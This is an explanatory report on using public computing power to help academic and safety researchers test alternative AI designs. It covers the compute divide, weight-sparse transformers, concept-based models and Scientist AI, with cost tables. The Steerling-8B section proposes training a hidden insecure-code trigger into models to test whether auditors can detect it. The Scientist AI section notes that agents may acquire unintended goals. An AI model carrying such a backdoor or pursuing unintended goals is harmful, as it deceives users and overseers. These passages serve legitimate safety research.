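# Public computing power for academic and safety researchers as a way to influence which AI designs prevail

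## Public compute and the argument for using it to influence AI design

Compute is the computing power that people use to train, run or study AI models. Public compute is the part that governments pay for and open to particular groups, mostly researchers. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines it in roughly this way and sorts existing programmes into four types. A state can run general-purpose supercomputers that serve many sciences, as the US Department of Energy does. It can also build machines specifically for AI, support a network of smaller data centres, or hand out vouchers for commercial cloud services, as India does. Programmes can combine these types. The main US programme, the National AI Research Resource, combines federal supercomputers with cloud credits donated by firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Lawfare.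 The UK has its own AI Research Resource. Charities also pay for clusters of AI chips and lend time on them to AI safety researchers, which serves the same purpose for those researchers even though the money is not public.

Governments have bought supercomputers for decades, for weapons simulation, weather forecasting and climate research. Some people now hope that such programmes could also change the direction of AI. Companies train nearly all large AI models, and most of these models build on one design, the transformer, introduced in 2017. If outside researchers had enough compute to test designs that companies have not pursued, especially ones that might be easier to make safe, companies might adopt some of them.

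### Terms and units

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The two are easy to confuse because the speed is often written as "FLOPS".

Most programmes award compute in GPU-hours. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the kind of chip that does most AI work, and one GPU-hour is the use of one such chip for one hour. Converting GPU-hours into FLOP takes the chip's peak speed and an estimate of how much of that speed a real job attains. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, does about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. Chips spend part of every run waiting for data from memory or from each other, so 40% of the peak is a sensible planning figure:

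10^15 FLOP per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour

Badly tuned training jobs run far below a chip's peak speed. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) measured what academics can train on the machines they have, and found that models run with default settings took six times as long to train as chip specifications alone implied. Older chips are also slower. The A100, the H100's predecessor, has about a third of the H100's peak speed.

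A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, each a word or part of a word, that a language model learns from. Training takes more FLOP when a model has more parameters or learns from more tokens.

An architecture is the set of parts in a neural network and the way information passes between them. A training paradigm is the general method by which a model learns, such as predicting text and then practising tasks for reward (reinforcement learning). An alternative design is an architecture or training paradigm that differs substantially from the standard way of building and training transformers. Alignability is how easily developers can make a kind of AI system do what they intend, and check that it does. It is a property of the kind of system more than of any single model. Two designs could be equally capable while one is much harder to inspect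 or correct.

### The gap between universities and industry

The phrase "compute divide" goes back to Ahmed and Wahed's *The De-democratization of AI* (2020). They studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and took 2012 as the turning point because that year a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they built a comparison from areas of computer science that neural networks had barely affected. Relative to that comparison, the largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference. Universities in the world's top 50 published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer.

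Models cost more to produce than papers, and the shift toward industry was larger for models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined about 650 notable models and identified those in the top quarter for compute among their contemporaries. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Industry teams working alone produced about 81% in 2022. The largest academic-led model that learned from unlabelled data, as language models do, was a protein model called ProtT5-XXL. Its developers trained it on public supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but still used less than 1% of the compute used to train industry's largest model.

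Later figures are starker. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, November 2026) cites figures showing that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and academia produced none. For 2025, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute, counts 87 notable models from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, two from other bodies and one from academia. The list does not cover every model, because Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, selects models by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations. Still, no plausible correction would close a gap of 87 to one.

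The computing power available to individual researchers is less well documented. The usual source is a survey that Khandelwal and colleagues ran over three weeks in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and the better-equipped had four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, 41% could not link several machines for one job, and 10% had access to H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues circulated the survey by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, and only 50 people from 35 institutions answered, most of them doctoral students, so the percentages are rough. Allen and Taufer still quote the survey in late 2026, apparently because there is nothing newer.

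Much larger studies of published papers give a similar picture. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from 2022 to 2024 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others adapt, and found a median of four GPUs per accepted paper. That is probably an underestimate. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with what the first author told them, and 46% of those first authors had used more GPUs than the paper disclosed.

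Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Among papers that gave enough detail, the median hardware rose from about 91 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025, which is almost exactly the rating of four A100s. That is nearly fourteenfold growth in five years, but the compute used to train notable models has grown much faster. Allen and Taufer report that it doubles roughly every five months, a rate that gives about 4,000-fold growth in five years. The comparison is loose, since one number describes the speed of hardware and the other the total computation in a training run. If anything, it understates how far universities lag, because the conference papers include those from companies.

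### The argument and its five links

The argument for steering AI with public compute starts from the premise that some architectures and methods are more alignable than others. *Which possible AI systems are relatively safe*, a post on an online AI safety forum, states this as a presumption and adds that, at equal capability, the more alignable ones would be preferable. Another post, *Which paths to powerful AI should be boosted*, concludes that if a safer path can compete, developers should advance it and publish their research on it, so that it gets ahead and even researchers who care little about safety switch to it. The post sets aside whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, because it seems very unlikely to arrive first, even though it may be safer than AI built from scratch.

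The same idea can be expressed in terms of an alignment tax, the additional cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with an unaligned one. According to *Alignment tax*, a reference page on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes between finding ways to pay the tax, for instance by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, and reducing it. One way to reduce it is to advance the algorithms that are already easier to align, and providing compute to outside researchers is one way to do that.

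Public compute can change which AI designs prevail only if someone supplies enough of it, it goes to alternative designs, the experiments are feasible, the results are convincing, and companies adopt the design. A government could therefore supply plenty of chips and still have no effect. Moderate doubts about each step compound. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7^5). The 70% is only an illustration, and the steps are not independent, since a striking result makes adoption more likely.

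Supply is the link that governments control most directly. It fails if public machines are too small for the experiments that matter, and a machine that is large enough today may not stay so. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, to the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. At that rate, a public machine that never expands keeps only about 9% of its original share after two years. Researchers can also rent compute, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers (2025)* notes while documenting the growing share of AI supercomputers that companies own. But most academics lack the budget to rent, and renting is expensive over time. According to Khandelwal and colleagues, a machine with eight A100s in 2024 cost less than $200,000 to buy and about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years.

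State-funded supercomputers can handle serious training runs. *If open source is to win, it must go public (2025)* gives two examples. The BigScience project trained its language model BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The group LAION used public compute at Jülich in Germany to develop OpenCLIP, an open counterpart to an OpenAI model that matches images with captions. But both projects made open versions of designs that companies had already shown to work.

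The main threat to allocation is that researchers with more compute may just do more of what they do now, much of which is studying models that companies released. Besiroglu and colleagues found that after Google published its language model BERT in 2018, the number of papers about BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021. They warned that free models of this kind can set standards that block competing ones. In Hao and colleagues' sample, only 13.3% of papers dealt with pre-training, the stage at which a model first learns from data and where most tests of a new architecture have to start.

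Allocation rules can also work against new designs. Participants in a workshop for the US National Science Foundation listed "exploring algorithmic and architectural novelty" among the kinds of work with an immediate need for large-scale resources (Gil and Jha, 2024, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*). Yet applicants for time on national machines must usually write a competitive proposal that lays out the work and its expected outcomes, and researchers trying an immature design often cannot predict either. A safety mandate does not remove the problem. In their list of what public compute should support, Besiroglu and colleagues put the scrutiny and safety of large models ahead of high-risk research that might yield "new paradigms in AI". Both are worthwhile, but a programme could spend everything on the first and make transformers safer without affecting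 which designs prevail.

Whether researchers can test a new design depends on the size of the model. Pythia-1B, an open transformer with a billion parameters, was originally trained on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that with careful tuning four A100s could repeat the run in 18 days and four H100s in eight. The H100 version comes to 768 GPU-hours, or about 10^21 FLOP, which a well-equipped university group can manage. The 6.9-billion-parameter version would occupy four A100s for 170 days. Mamba, which replaces the transformer's central mechanism, would need 133 days on the same four chips at 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 71 for a Pythia of equal size. (Each model followed its own published recipe, so the difference may not be due to architecture alone.) These estimates are for repeating a run that already worked, and a group with a new design would also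 need compute for its failed attempts. Public compute won't influence which designs prevail if the informative experiments are larger than any allocation, or if nobody is there to run them. Large runs need specialists in distributed computing, and universities employ few.

How convincing results are depends partly on the scale of the experiments and partly on the care taken with them. The citation evidence on scale is mildly encouraging for outsiders. Chen and colleagues found that between 2020 and 2023 the top fifth of papers by hardware held 84 to 90% of the computing capability in their sample but drew only 27 to 32% of the citations. Having ten times the hardware was associated with a rise of about 3.5 points in a paper's citation percentile. Researchers therefore do pay attention to small experiments, and only slightly more to large ones. But citing a paper commits a researcher to nothing.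 A company deciding whether to use a full-size training run on a new design has reason to ask for much stronger evidence, and a comparison against a badly tuned transformer will not satisfy it.

Careful experiments can correct the field even when they come late. OpenAI's CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, made large gains in 2021. Researchers at first credited these to its contrastive training objective, which teaches a model to pair each image with its own caption rather than with others. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective contributed less than researchers had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues think the delay led the field to settle too soon on one approach, and they consider academic laboratories the natural place for such experiments.

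Adoption is the step a public programme controls least. Companies have years of tuning and specialised software invested in the transformer, and they may judge that a better design is not worth switching to. Davies and Vipra raise a common worry about public compute, that established firms may capture the value of the investment, and recommend conditions on access to prevent it. But anyone who wants to influence which designs prevail wants those firms to use the results. The danger is that a company takes from a public result whatever saves it money and leaves out the property that made the design easier to check.

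## Designs that companies neglect, and those with a safety case

The argument for steering AI with public compute assumes that companies leave good designs untested. Companies do concentrate on the transformer, but they may have tried the alternatives and found them worse. People who think companies neglect good designs usually say that today's dominant methods won partly by luck, and that AI research has become narrower as a result.

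### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits existing chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Chips do some operations much faster than others. Researchers whose ideas rely on the fast operations can run more experiments and train larger models for the same money, so they get better results. Those results attract investment, programmers write software for the winning idea, and chip designers make the next chips even faster at the operations it needs. Rival ideas that need different operations then look even worse by comparison.

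Neural networks lost this lottery for decades before they won it. According to *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020), many of the key concepts date from the 1950s and 1980s, but nobody could use them at scale until the 2010s. Most of a neural network's computing time goes to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does only a few of these multiplications at once, while a GPU does thousands because its designers built it for video games, which need similar arithmetic. In 2012 Google's DistBelief system was training networks on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores, while AlexNet, that year's ImageNet winner, was trained on two GPUs.

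Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg, two Google DeepMind researchers, draw that comparison in a 2025 essay for the blog Computer Architecture Today. They argue that the lottery is still running. Researchers routinely rewrite new problems as chains of matrix multiplications, because anything in that form benefits at once from decades of work on chips and compilers. Nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence fits that form. The essay also presents an opposing view based on the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that the methods which improve most with added compute eventually win. On this view, deep learning won on merit, and a shared type of chip lets ideas compete on equal terms. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg reply that nobody would notice the lottery until the field badly needed a different kind of hardware. That may be right, but it is hard to test because it concerns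 ideas that nobody has been able to try.

The hardware lottery also limits what public compute can do. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs, so a public GPU cluster would not have helped them much. Developing a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, far beyond a normal research grant. A programme that buys only GPUs can help designs that run tolerably well on GPUs, and may strengthen the feedback loop for those designs.

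### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tried to measure the narrowing. They downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, an online repository, and picked out those on AI. An algorithm sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and the team discarded 193 of these as too generic or too hard to interpret.

They used three measures of diversity. Balance is how evenly the papers spread over the topics. Weitzman diversity adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has, so a few unusual papers can keep it high. The Rao-Stirling index combines the two:

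D = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs of different topics

Here pᵢ is the share of research on topic i, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is small when the two often appear in the same papers. Suppose a field has only two topics, at a distance of 0.8. If each has half the research, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 (the 2 is there because each pair counts in both orders). If one topic grows to 90%, the index falls to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.144.

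Klinger and colleagues found that diversity, as measured by balance and the Rao-Stirling index, rose strongly after 2012 and then stagnated from 2017. Weitzman diversity grew earlier and levelled off more smoothly. The general pattern held with a different definition of AI papers, a different topic algorithm and a sample with equal numbers of papers from each year. Diversity stopped growing, and on some measures it may have begun to fall, which is a weaker finding than the word "narrowing" suggests.

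Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015 and found that papers with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies specialised in areas such as language, vision, recommendation systems and faster computation on GPUs, while universities did relatively more work on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. Papers with a company author also received about twice as many citations, even after adjustment for topic, year and number of contributors, so company research may influence what everyone else works on.

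The evidence is weaker at the level of individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. They made 18 estimates of the effect of being a company on research diversity, varying the diversity measure and the statistical model. Most of the estimates were negative, but only five of the 18 differ from zero at the 5% level, judging by the reported t-values.

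This study does not settle whether companies neglect architectures. Its topics are mostly subjects and techniques, so a paper on medical scans and one on translation count as different even if both use the same architecture. The data also end in 2020, before most of the growth in large language models. The study does give some reason to doubt that universities would restore variety, because the organisations with the narrowest research included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, alongside Google and Microsoft. Those universities are also well placed to win a competition for public compute.

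### Private money for alternatives

Investors and large companies have since put a good deal of money into alternatives. IBM and Nvidia have released language models that combine transformer layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing each token with all earlier ones. Other groups are working on diffusion language models, which start with a noisy or masked passage and refine many tokens at once over several rounds, whereas a standard model writes one token at a time. Google showed an experimental version, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. Inception, a start-up that sells diffusion models under the name Mercury, raised $50 million that November.

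The largest investment is in world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, for example from video. Yann LeCun, who has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to general intelligence, left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs. In March 2026 the company raised about $1.03 billion, a large sum for a company with no product. This shows that investors will fund a radical departure from language models when a famous researcher proposes it and the possible profits are large.

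A less famous researcher with an early idea may still struggle to raise money, because investors want some evidence before they commit, and gathering it takes compute. But this gap is much smaller than "neglect" implies, and it closes once the idea shows promise.

### Two kinds of neglect

Neglected designs include those that could make money and those whose main benefit is safety. If a design of the first kind works, a company that tests it gets a cheaper or better product. Researchers can use public compute to run the early experiments, and if these succeed, companies have their own reasons to continue. If the experiments fail, the companies were probably right to leave the idea alone.

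With the second kind, a company pays the full cost of a safer design and receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a design costs a company an extra $100 million and reduces the risk of accidents by an amount worth $1 billion to everyone affected. If the company captures 5% of that benefit, through customers who pay more for safety or through lower legal risk, it gains $50 million and loses $50 million overall. It will not adopt the design even though society would come out $900 million ahead. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

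Economists have made a similar argument about variety in technology generally. Klinger and colleagues describe a model by Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to improve the dominant technology, even when society would be better off if some of them worked on an alternative. In another model, by Kevin Bryan and Jorge Lemus, firms race toward the discoveries that pay soonest and neglect research with larger but later benefits. Both models cover alternatives that might turn out better in any respect. The problem is worse when the benefit is safety, because many of the people who would gain are not the company's customers.

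Companies do invest in some safer designs. They suffer when their products misbehave, and some pay for research that has no obvious product. OpenAI developed weight-sparse transformers, perhaps the clearest case of a design that trades performance for easier inspection. Some safety properties may also attract customers, since a bank that has to explain why it refused a loan might pay more for a model it can inspect. The shared-benefit argument implies only that companies will invest too little in such designs.

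Showing that a commercial design works may be enough for companies to adopt it, but a design that experiments confirm is safer may still be too expensive to adopt. Researchers then have to use public compute to lower the alignment tax until companies will accept the design or a government can reasonably require it.

Klinger and colleagues point out that politicians, like companies, prefer technologies with quick economic returns, and that officials know less than researchers about which alternatives are good. Public demand can also cause lock-in. Early military orders led the nuclear industry to settle on light-water reactors, which were less suitable for civilian use. Klinger and colleagues include independent academic compute among the possible remedies, but they do not confidently recommend any of them. They also doubt that targeted public research would have much effect unless other policies,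 such as penalties for algorithmic failures, gave companies a reason to switch.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In an ordinary ("dense") transformer, almost all the weights, which set the strength of connections inside the network, are non-zero. Each neuron therefore receives signals from many parts of the network. The network also seems to store several unrelated concepts in the same neurons, which researchers call superposition. Both properties make it hard to work out why a model gave a particular answer.

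Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of the connections in transformers (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept only the largest values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. With so few connections, a network has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

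They trained these models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible continuations. One task was to close quoted text with the right quotation mark, single or double. For each task they searched for the smallest part of the network, which they call a circuit, that could still do it with every other neuron held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine connections. When the researchers removed only the circuits, the models did much worse on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

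The researchers could also use a circuit to predict mistakes. The circuit that tracked nested brackets worked by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to close the brackets wrongly, and it did. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Predicting a mistake correctly is better evidence that researchers understand a model than a plausible description of what a neuron does.

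OpenAI released the models, and other researchers have used them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined one of the coding models, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and a small Pythia as another dense comparison. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models could be explained individually, while the dense models showed nothing comparable.

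However, Gao and colleagues report that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. At that rate, training a sparse model to match the billion-parameter Pythia would take 77,000 to 770,000 H100-hours instead of about 770. The running cost is the greater obstacle to adoption, because a company trains a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it.

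Hardware accounts for part of this. GPUs multiply full matrices quickly and gain little from zeros scattered irregularly through them. Gao and colleagues think the overhead could be reduced by better software, better training methods and combining sparse networks with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. But they think sparse networks are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, and they call it infeasible to train an interpretable frontier model this way. They had trouble keeping their own models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

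Weight-sparse transformers are therefore a poor candidate to replace the standard design, but they may be more useful for studying it. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with a dense model and added "bridges", small layers that convert the internal state of one model into that of the other. In two examples, they changed a single concept in the sparse model and used the bridge to apply the change to the dense model, whose answer shifted in the expected direction. They describe this as preliminary, and it is still an assumption that large dense models contain the same kinds of circuits as small sparse ones.

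They propose two further experiments. The first is to train a series of sparse models up to the capability of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If sparse training needs 100 times as much compute, matching GPT-3 would take 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or about six months on 5,000 H100s. If it needs 1,000 times as much, it would take five years on the same chips. Newer training methods reach GPT-3's level with much less compute, so the actual requirement should be lower, but it would still be very large for a public programme. The second experiment is to train a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of behaviours, such as deception or refusal. This needs far less compute, and a university group could attempt it with an open dense model. If it worked on a behaviour that matters for safety, companies could use the method without changing their architecture.

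### A language model with named concepts

Other researchers build interpretability into the way a model produces its answers. In February 2026, Guide Labs, a San Francisco start-up, released Steerling-8B, a model of this kind with eight billion parameters, trained on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Before it chooses the next piece of text, the model passes information through a layer in which tens of thousands of units represent concepts that people have labelled, and further units represent concepts that emerged during training. The score for each possible token is largely a sum of contributions from these units, so users can see which concepts made a word more likely and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

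This structure takes much less compute than weight sparsity. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed about 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 45,000 H100-hours. Guide Labs says Steerling-8B performs in the same range as models trained on two to seven times as much data. The release therefore shows that a model of useful size can have this structure without losing most of its ability.

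It is much less clear that the named concepts capture what the model is doing. Some information bypasses the concept units through a separate path, and a unit labelled "legal advice" may carry other information as well. A model could also combine harmless-looking concepts into a harmful plan, in which case a list of active concepts would reveal little.

Researchers could train an ordinary transformer on the same data and with the same compute as the concept model, which would directly measure how much performance the interpretable design gives up. They could also train a hidden bad habit into both models, such as writing insecure code when a certain phrase appears, and ask independent teams to find it. If the team with the concept model did no better, the design would have little to offer for safety. A large public allocation could easily cover both experiments, and neither has an obvious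 commercial sponsor.

### Scientist AI

The most ambitious of these proposals, Scientist AI, changes what an AI system learns to do. Leading companies are building agents, which plan and act to reach goals, and such systems may acquire goals that nobody intended. Scientist AI would instead explain and predict, without goals of its own. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the idea in February 2025. That June, Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

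Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how Scientist AI would work. The first step is to rewrite the training data. A language model normally learns to continue text as a person would, and may pick up human aims as a result. Scientist AI's training data would instead present most text as a record of what someone said. "Author A wrote that X is true" is a fact even when X is false. Only direct measurements, proofs and similar evidence would count as facts about the world.

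The second step is to train a Predictor on these records. It estimates the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence, and treats claims such as X as hypotheses that might explain why people wrote what they did. For harder questions, a second component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor evaluates each one. Training rewards the Predictor only for fitting a fixed set of data, not for what happens after people act on its answers, so it has no direct incentive to influence them.

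The last step is a guardrail, in which the Predictor estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a harm the designers have specified. If the increase is too large, the system withholds the answer. For example, the designers might block any answer that would raise the chance of a serious accident from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues support the design with a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would cause too much harm even behind the guardrail. Their bound is:

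P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The bound comes from sorting all possible Predictors into bands by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. The bound, R times C, holds in every band, so it also holds for all of them together. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a billion.

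The proof's usefulness depends on whether R and C are small. To show why R might be, Bengio and colleagues consider a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Serious harm to 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments for each user, or 10,000 in all. If each judgment had a 1% chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 occurring would be 10^-20,000. They note that this is only a heuristic and that the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A Predictor that did not recognise one form of manipulation could make most of those 10,000 errors for that reason alone, and R might then be much larger than the example suggests.

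Researchers also can't measure R directly. Networks with random weights almost never score well, so sampling them gives little information about the bands that matter. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many Predictors from different starting points and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

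Other parts of the design are unfinished. It includes requirements for how the data should be rewritten, but no complete algorithm for doing so. The claims about accuracy hold in the limit of unlimited data and compute. A Predictor might still contain information that it could not put into words. The safety argument does not extend to agents that people build on top of a Predictor.

Unlike weight sparsity, Scientist AI has no published estimate of how much extra computing power it needs. The rewriting adds work before training begins, and the Explainer adds work for each difficult question. The ban on rewarding the Predictor for consequences could be a bigger drawback than either, because companies have improved their recent models a great deal with reinforcement learning. LawZero's researchers would have to achieve those gains another way or accept a system that is less capable on its own.

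The missing experiment is to train a working Predictor of reasonable size and compare it with a standard language model trained with the same data and compute. Researchers could test how well each estimates probabilities, whether it tells users what they want to hear, and how often it lets a harmful action through as a guardrail. They could then repeat the comparison at several sizes to see whether any advantage grows or shrinks.

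LawZero now has the money to attempt this. It had raised just over US$35 million by August 2025, according to Hemmadi (2025) in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, part of which will pay for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, as Riehl (2026) reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. This public funding comes close to directly testing whether governments can finance a safer design that companies have little reason to develop.

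LawZero's first product may not displace existing AI designs, however. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, the immediate goal is a guardrail that attaches to existing models. A company could buy the guardrail and keep training the same transformers. The article also reports the hope that LawZero's methods might eventually lead to a completely new model, an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude.

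## What it costs to test a new design, and what small tests miss

Most experiments on a new design begin with training a model from scratch. Researchers usually estimate the cost with a rule of thumb, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, write as:

FLOP for training ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from counting the work on one token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much work, or four more operations per parameter.

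The table shows the rule applied to four sizes of run, with a frontier model for comparison. The hours are estimates for H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. The prices are estimates based on $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour, the range that *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses for the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed.

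| Run | FLOP | H100-hours | Rental cost | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 85 | $130–$255 | 21 hours |
| 8 billion parameters, 160 billion tokens | 7.7 × 10^21 | 5,400 | $8,000–$16,000 | 8 weeks |
| 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10^23 | 120,000 | $180,000–$360,000 | 3.4 years |
| 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.4 million | $6.6–$13 million | 125 years |
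| Frontier model, 2026 | 10^27 | 700 million | $1–$2 billion | 20,000 years |

The last column uses four GPUs because the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had four, though few respondents had H100s. The hours may also be too low. Denain and Wu assume that companies reach only 15 to 35% of peak speed in this kind of training, and at 15% every time and cost figure would be 2.7 times as large.

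The two cheapest runs use 20 tokens per parameter, which gives roughly the best model for a fixed training budget. Companies go far beyond that ratio because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheaper to run than a large one trained on less. The 70-billion-parameter run is about the scale of the largest model in Meta's first Llama 3 release in 2024.

Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites an October 2026 New York Times count of nearly 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI also estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

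The rule works less well for unusual architectures, because it assumes that a model uses each parameter once per token. For a mixture-of-experts model, researchers should count only the parameters used for each token. A model that sends text through the same layers several times reuses their parameters, so it needs more computation than the rule implies. The rule also underestimates the computation that ordinary transformers need for long passages, because comparing tokens with each other adds computation without adding parameters.

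*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting the operations per token for each architecture. One of its models nominally has a billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens, the last 10 billion in very long passages. The rule gives 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP for this run, but the paper's count is 1.47 × 10^21, about 50% more. Even a correct count leaves out the extra hours a design needs if it runs inefficiently on GPUs.

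Testing a safer but less efficient design can take as much compute as a much larger run in the table. Suppose the design needs 100 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same ability, which is the low end of the range for weight-sparse models. Matching the smallest run in the table would then take 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 8,500 GPU-hours. That is more than an ordinary eight-billion-parameter model needs, and it would occupy four H100s for three months.

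### The cost of a fair comparison

One training run proves very little about a new design. Researchers have spent years tuning the transformer, so a new design may lose to it only because it had the wrong settings. Researchers choose these settings, called hyperparameters, before training starts. They include the learning rate (how far each step changes the model) and the batch size (how many tokens the model processes between changes).

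ArchSpace, a public platform that Wang and colleagues run from Shanghai, has a standard procedure for comparing a new architecture with existing ones, which gives a good idea of how much compute a test takes. Researchers train the new architecture at five budgets between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and plot how its loss falls as compute increases. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They then compare the curve with those of two published baselines, one based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and the other on OLMo 3, an open American model.

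The simplest version of this test uses the baseline's settings throughout and needs one run per budget. The five runs total 1.44 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 100 GPU-hours. A more careful version trains models of four to six sizes at each budget, which takes 400 to 600 GPU-hours. The most thorough version also tunes the learning rate and batch size for every model. With the grid of 16 combinations that Wang and colleagues give as an example, this takes between 6,500 and 9,700 GPU-hours.

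Settings borrowed from the baseline make sense only when the new design resembles it. A small change to a transformer therefore takes about 100 GPU-hours to check, while a radical departure can take 64 to 96 times as many. This puts radical designs at a disadvantage, which are the ones a programme for safer AI would want to test.

Designs that do well go on to a longer test, which trains a billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens. One such run takes about 1,000 GPU-hours if the researchers already know good settings. Wang and colleagues used about 11,000 GPU-hours to find good settings for their Qwen3.5 baseline. A thorough test of an unfamiliar architecture would therefore take something like 20,000 GPU-hours, even though the baselines need no further compute. With a 100-fold overhead, it would take two million.

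Researchers can't save much by stopping weak runs early. In the longer test, runs with a low learning rate were ahead for most of training. The run that Wang and colleagues selected had a higher rate and reached the lowest loss only in the final phase, when the learning rate falls toward zero.

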